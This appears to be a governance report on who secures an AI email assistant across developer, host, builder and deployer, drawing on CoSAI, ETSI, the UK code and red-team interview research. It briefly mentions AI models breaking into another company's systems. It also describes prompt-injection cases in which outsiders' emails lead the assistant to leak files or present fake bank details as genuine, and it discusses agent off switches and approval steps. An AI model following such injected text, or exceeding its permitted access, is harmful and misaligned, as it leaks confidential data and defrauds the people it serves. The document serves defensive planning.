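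### Four kinds of deployment

A deployed system usually involves a model developer, a cloud host that runs the model, an application builder and a deployer, though one organisation can fill several of these roles. Microsoft divides the work into three layers. The platform layer is the model and the infrastructure that runs it, the application layer includes the system prompt, plugins and retrieved data, and the usage layer covers staff, accounts and company policies. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, so a customer that builds more of the system has more to secure.

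| Case | Model developer | Cloud host | Application builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought assistant | Tests the model and documents its weaknesses | Runs the model and keeps customers' data apart | The supplier writes the system prompt, filters and tools | Decides who may use it and which data it can reach |
| Application on a hosted model | The same | The same, often with basic filters | The company writes the prompt, retrieval, tools and safeguards | The same company, with the same decisions |
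| Self-hosted open-weight model | Publishes the weights and documentation | Supplies computers, storage and networks, if the company rents them | The company, as above | The company also runs, filters, monitors and updates the model |
| Agent with access to company systems | Documents how well the model resists injected instructions | Isolates the running agent | Builds the limits, logs, approval step and off switch | Decides what the agent may do alone and who can stop it |

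A customer that buys a finished assistant has the least to do. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so its customers had nothing to install. But each customer had decided which files its employees could open, and therefore which files Copilot could open. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with products like Copilot because these demand the least expertise. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it isn't a neutral adviser, but the advice is sound for a company without AI engineers. The disadvantage is that the customer can see much less of the model and depends on the supplier's safety systems, both of which CoSAI lists among the risks.

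Our company fits the second case. It buys access to a model and builds the assistant around it, so it is both the application builder and the deployer. The developer is responsible for how easily an injected instruction can influence the model, but the company is responsible for giving the assistant a reply tool and access to shared files.

A company that runs an open-weight model on computers it controls can keep its mail there too, which may matter a lot to a law firm or a hospital. But it may have no supplier to call when something goes wrong. It also has to provide every filter and alarm itself, and notice when a better version of the model comes out.

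The agent case overlaps with the other three, since a company can buy, build or self-host an agent. It differs in how much the software does without a person. CoSAI grades this from level 0, where the system only provides information, to level 5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. The original email assistant, which sent replies that nobody had seen, was closest to level 4. Requiring a person to press a button before each message is sent moves it to about level 2.

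Under CoSAI's scheme, the application builder is accountable at level 2 for making the approval step work. At level 4, the builder shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform, while the deployer remains accountable for setting the agent's boundaries. CoSAI also calls for a test of human override every quarter at level 2, and a test of the off switch every month or after each deployment at level 4.

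### Where the published schemes disagree

Three other documents name roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) lists 243 control objectives, with separate guidelines for each of five roles. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) became the basis for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard with nearly the same text.

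| Role | Microsoft | Cloud Security Alliance | UK code and ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Platform layer | Model Provider | Developer |
| Cloud host | Platform layer | Cloud Service Provider | No role of its own |
| Supplier of the software that connects models to a business | Platform or application layer | Orchestrated Service Provider | Developer, if it creates or adapts the system |
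| Application builder | Application layer | Application Provider | Developer |
| Deployer | Usage layer | AI Customer | System Operator |
| Whoever controls access to the data | Usage layer | No role of its own | Data Custodian |

The word "developer" causes the most confusion. In the UK code and the ETSI standard, it covers anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, so OpenAI and our company of 400 people are both Developers. ETSI requires Developers to document where public training data came from. Our company can't do that for a model it didn't train, so it has to work out which Developer duties apply to it. The Cloud Security Alliance avoids this problem by separating the roles, so a company that rents its model needs to read only the guidelines for Application Providers and AI Customers. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that version 1.1 of the matrix added a section on model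 security with 13 controls, including protection of the weights. Most of these would be little use to such a company.

The cloud host hardly appears in the UK code. The code recommends, but does not require, that Developers and System Operators make sure their contracts with cloud companies support the code's other requirements. It probably doesn't cover a firm that sells models or components without developing or deploying them. A firm that only resells the mail connector might therefore have no duties under the code, although it might be the only supplier the company deals with.

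The schemes also differ on whether two parties can hold the same duty. Many provisions in the UK code and the ETSI standard begin with "Developers and System Operators shall". CoSAI requires exactly one accountable party for each component, because shared duties let everyone wait for somebody else. CoSAI's rule is better for an incident outside working hours, but CoSAI breaks it by sharing accountability at levels 4 and 5, where knowing who is accountable matters most.

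For the email assistant, the most important disagreement is over retrieved data, because strangers' instructions arrive there. Microsoft leaves data security and governance with the customer in every case. The UK code gives control of data permissions to the Data Custodian, which here is also the company. CoSAI assigns retrieved documents to the application developer in a bought product and to the customer in a self-hosted one. Our company's application runs on a hosted platform, and for that case CoSAI's table lists only "Shared". The company should treat the whole retrieval step as its own responsibility, since it wrote the software that mixes strangers' emails with confidential files.

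### Inside the deploying company

A contract can assign a duty to "the customer", but a particular person still has to do the work. In a typical company, the parts are:

- The board sets the amount of risk the company will tolerate and decides on anything above it.
- The security chief sets security rules, commissions the red team and can stop an unsafe system.
- The product owner runs the assistant, pays for fixes and wants it to launch on time.
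- The red team attacks the assistant and reports what it finds.
- Legal and privacy staff check contracts, the use of personal data and any duty to notify people of a leak.
- Internal audit checks afterwards whether everyone did what the records claim, and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines.

The red team shouldn't approve the system it tested. Approval would mean vouching that no serious flaw remained, which no tester can honestly do for a model that accepts any text. If testers had to give approval, a cautious one might refuse every launch, and one under pressure might stop looking for flaws as the deadline approached. Testers who had approved a system would also have a reason not to find flaws in it later that they had missed the first time.

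At Microsoft, the red team finds risks and product teams fix them. This keeps testers from judging their own fixes, and it leaves each fix to the team that knows the code and has to maintain it. The testers can still recommend a fix, as they did with the approval button. ETSI requires System Operators to test before deployment but, surprisingly, only recommends independent testers.

CoSAI suggests a governance committee with an executive sponsor and leads for compliance, security operations, applications, infrastructure and suppliers. The committee leaves out internal audit, which makes sense because auditors who vote on a decision can't judge it independently later. It also leaves out the red team, which is riskier because the committee may hear about the red team's findings only from the person who wants to launch the product. The red team should present serious findings to the committee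 directly, but not vote.

A company of 400 people won't have a separate person for every role, and may hire an outside auditor for a few days a year. Combining some roles does little harm, such as having one lawyer handle both contracts and privacy. But the product owner shouldn't also be the one who accepts a serious risk in the product.

### Who may accept residual risk?

The UK code and the ETSI standard warn that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. Developers must tell System Operators about threats they can't resolve, and System Operators must tell users. When a developer warns about prompt injection, the deployer must therefore decide what to do about it.

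The person who accepts a risk needs the authority to refuse it and enough responsibility for the business to be affected by any loss. For the email assistant, the product owner could accept the risk of an occasional reply in the wrong tone. Only the chief operating officer should accept a risk rated high, and the board should decide on any risk above the limit it has set. The security chief advises, and should be able to take a disagreement to the board. If the security chief accepted the risk, the product owner would benefit from the launch while the security chief took the blame for a leak.

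Suppose the button works and the remaining risk is that employees approve malicious messages without reading them. The chief operating officer could accept this risk for six months, on condition that the decision is reviewed sooner if more than 5% of approvals come within a second of the message appearing. If the acceptance has no end date, it can end up covering later models without anyone deciding that it should. The officer cannot make an unlawful use lawful by accepting the risk, or consent on behalf of customers whose details are in the files.

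### The email assistant from purchase to retirement

The table shows one reasonable division of the work. Only one person makes each decision, even when several people do the work.

| Stage | Who does the work | Who decides | What suppliers owe | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The product owner compares suppliers; security, legal and privacy staff check them | Chief operating officer | Known weaknesses, test results, notice of changes | Supplier assessment and contract |
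| Testing | The red team attacks; programmers run the staging copy | Security chief, on scope and stop conditions | Permission for any test that touches their servers | Red-team report |
| Release | Programmers fix; the red team retests; the product owner asks to launch | Chief operating officer, or the board if the risk exceeds its limit | Answers about flaws in their own components | Signed decision on residual risk, with an end date |
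| Model update | Programmers rerun the standard attacks | Product owner if results stay within the limit; otherwise chief operating officer | Advance notice and continued access to the old version | Approved version and test results |
| Incident | Security staff contain it and save the logs; legal and privacy staff prepare notices | Security chief on stopping; chief operating officer on restarting | A contact who answers, logs and a fix | Timeline, cause and repairs |
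| Retirement | Programmers revoke access and delete data; privacy staff check what the company must keep | Product owner | Confirmation that they have deleted the company's data | Deletion record and updated inventory |

Internal audit doesn't appear because it should not take part in these decisions. An auditor might pick one model update at random and ask for the approved version, the test results and the name of the person who made the decision.

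When the company buys a system, it has to know what evidence to request. CoSAI's minimum evidence from a model developer includes red-team results, bias evaluations and a model card, which describes the model's intended uses and test results. The minimum from a cloud host includes an independent audit of security controls, a summary of penetration tests and agreed response times for incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a questionnaire that suppliers can use to assess themselves. Because the answers are self-reported, the company should ask for proof of the few that matter most, such as how the mail connector stores passwords.

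Different people decide when to stop the assistant and when to restart it because mistakes in the two decisions have different consequences. If the security chief stops it for a false alarm, employees have to read their own mail for a few hours, but if somebody restarts it too soon, another file may leak.

Retiring a system is easy to neglect. Employees may stop using the assistant while its connector can still open their mailboxes. ETSI requires whoever decommissions a system to involve the Data Custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

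### A failure between two owners

Suppose the developer replaces the model behind the service six months after launch. The developer has tested the new model, which resists injected instructions better on average but is also more likely to repeat payment details from an email as fact. An outsider emails that a supplier has changed banks, the assistant's summary presents the new account as genuine, and an employee pays a fake invoice. The approval button doesn't prevent the payment, because the assistant didn't send anything.

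The developer considers the company responsible for testing the company's own application, but the company assumed that the developer tested new models. Nobody told the programmers that the model had changed. The company's earlier test found no misleading summaries in 40 runs, but it used the old model.

The ETSI standard doesn't fully close this gap. Developers should treat a major update as a new model and test it again, and System Operators must tell users before updating a model. Developers must also notify System Operators of security updates. But the standard doesn't explicitly require developers to give System Operators advance notice of every other change to a hosted model. It only recommends that developers help customers evaluate changes, for example by offering early access or versioned connections that let customers choose which model they use.

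A contract could require 30 days' notice, early access to the new model and continued access to the old one during that time. CoSAI says its framework sets no consequences for failures, so the contract also has to cover what happens if the developer doesn't give notice. A small customer may not be able to negotiate such terms with a large developer, but it can choose one that already offers fixed model versions.

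A release gate, which is a check that software must pass before people can use it, gives the company some protection without the developer's agreement. The assistant could compare the model's version number with a list of approved versions and stop producing summaries if the number isn't listed. Someone would then have to rerun the standard attacks, including those that plant false bank details, before adding the new version to the list. If the developer changed the model without changing its version number, the gate would miss the change. Regular reruns of the standard attacks might catch a large change but would probably miss a small one. Even with both measures, the company would still need to phone a supplier on a known number before paying into a new account.

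### When the organisation gets in the way

Even a clear responsibility table can fail if managers don't want to hear the red teaming results. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming of generative AI. They found participants on social and professional networks, then asked them to suggest others. The group included company testers, outside contractors, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. They used two interviews to refine the questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. Two researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the resulting 266 codes into themes.

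Participants complained most often that testing came too late. Eleven described testing that started after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, fixing a serious problem required expensive changes. One contractor's boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the red team should let the defenders win. Another contractor's team found a way to pause the sensors that fed an AI weather forecasting system, and the defenders could not fix the flaw. Leaders ordered the team to stop its attacks.

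Some organisations also limited testing to what a regulator might check. One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make a government chatbot repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, because regulators would probably go after the worst.

Red teams were often small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography to women after men complained about it or left. Assigning the work by sex did not reduce the harm, and the company should have limited everyone's exposure.

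These accounts can't show how common the problems are. The participants all worked in one country, and recruiting through personal contacts tends to find people with similar experiences. More than half had under a year of red-teaming experience, and five were university researchers who may have seen little of a company's decisions. The study didn't include interviews with the managers accused of suppressing findings, who might have had better reasons than the testers knew. Some of the paper's counts cover 15 people and others cover 17. The interviews are still useful evidence of how a red team can come under pressure, and they are detailed enough for another company to check for the same problems.

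Like Majumdar and colleagues, Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development, partly because testers then seem less disruptive. However, one participant in their interviews said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative. A company could reduce this problem by involving its own testers early and hiring outsiders for the final test.

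If the red team reports to the product owner, it will find it hard to refuse a hint to go easy. For the email assistant, the testers work for the security chief, who is the only person allowed to end the test early under the rules of engagement, and the full report goes to the chief operating officer. This wouldn't help if the chief operating officer were applying the pressure, so internal audit needs to be able to report directly to the board.

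### Who does what in an incident?

How organisations should divide duties in an incident is still unsettled, and NIST IR 8621, the report on NIST's May 2026 workshop, leaves the question for future work. A company that waits for official guidance on who should contact whom may therefore have no plan when its next incident occurs.

At the workshop, NIST proposed starting with separate work on cyberattacks against AI and on misuse and malfunction. The same division could cause trouble inside a company. Security staff would handle a leaked file, but they might not recognise it as an incident if an AI system gave dangerous advice to a distressed employee. It would be safer to have one place to report both kinds of problem and one person who decides who handles each report.

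The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. The practices include limiting each agent's access, building ways to stop it quickly, running drills and working with independent auditors. After an incident, they include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which nobody, including an attacker, told the agent to take the harmful action. The leaked takeover price does not meet this definition, because the attacker's email counts as an instruction. It is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and the company needs a plan for both kinds.

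The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Outsiders need one because the victim may have no contract with anyone involved. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was the developer, operator and tester, and the victim was another company. For the email assistant, the first warning might come from a customer who receives a confidential file by mistake, so the switchboard staff need to know whom to call.

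OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This principle is reasonable, but it doesn't establish who should lead the response when several of them control part of the cause. Here, the developer controls the model that followed the scammer's instructions, and the company controls the permissions that made the leak possible. The company should lead the response to the leak because it can switch off the reply tool immediately and knows whose information was in the file. The developer should investigate the model and warn other customers.

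CoSAI's example plan gives an incident commander about ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation, which is too short for anyone to reliably read an alert, understand it and decide. The security chief should instead approve rules in advance that let the software stop itself, for example if the assistant tries to send a message without a button press. A person can then decide whether the alarm was real.

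After that, the security staff save the logs before anybody changes the system, and the product owner contacts the suppliers. The privacy officer checks whether the file contained personal data, because EU law generally gives the company 72 hours after learning of such a leak to notify the regulator. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend checking and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The chief operating officer should therefore see the red team's retest before restarting the assistant, even if the product owner is sure the fix works.
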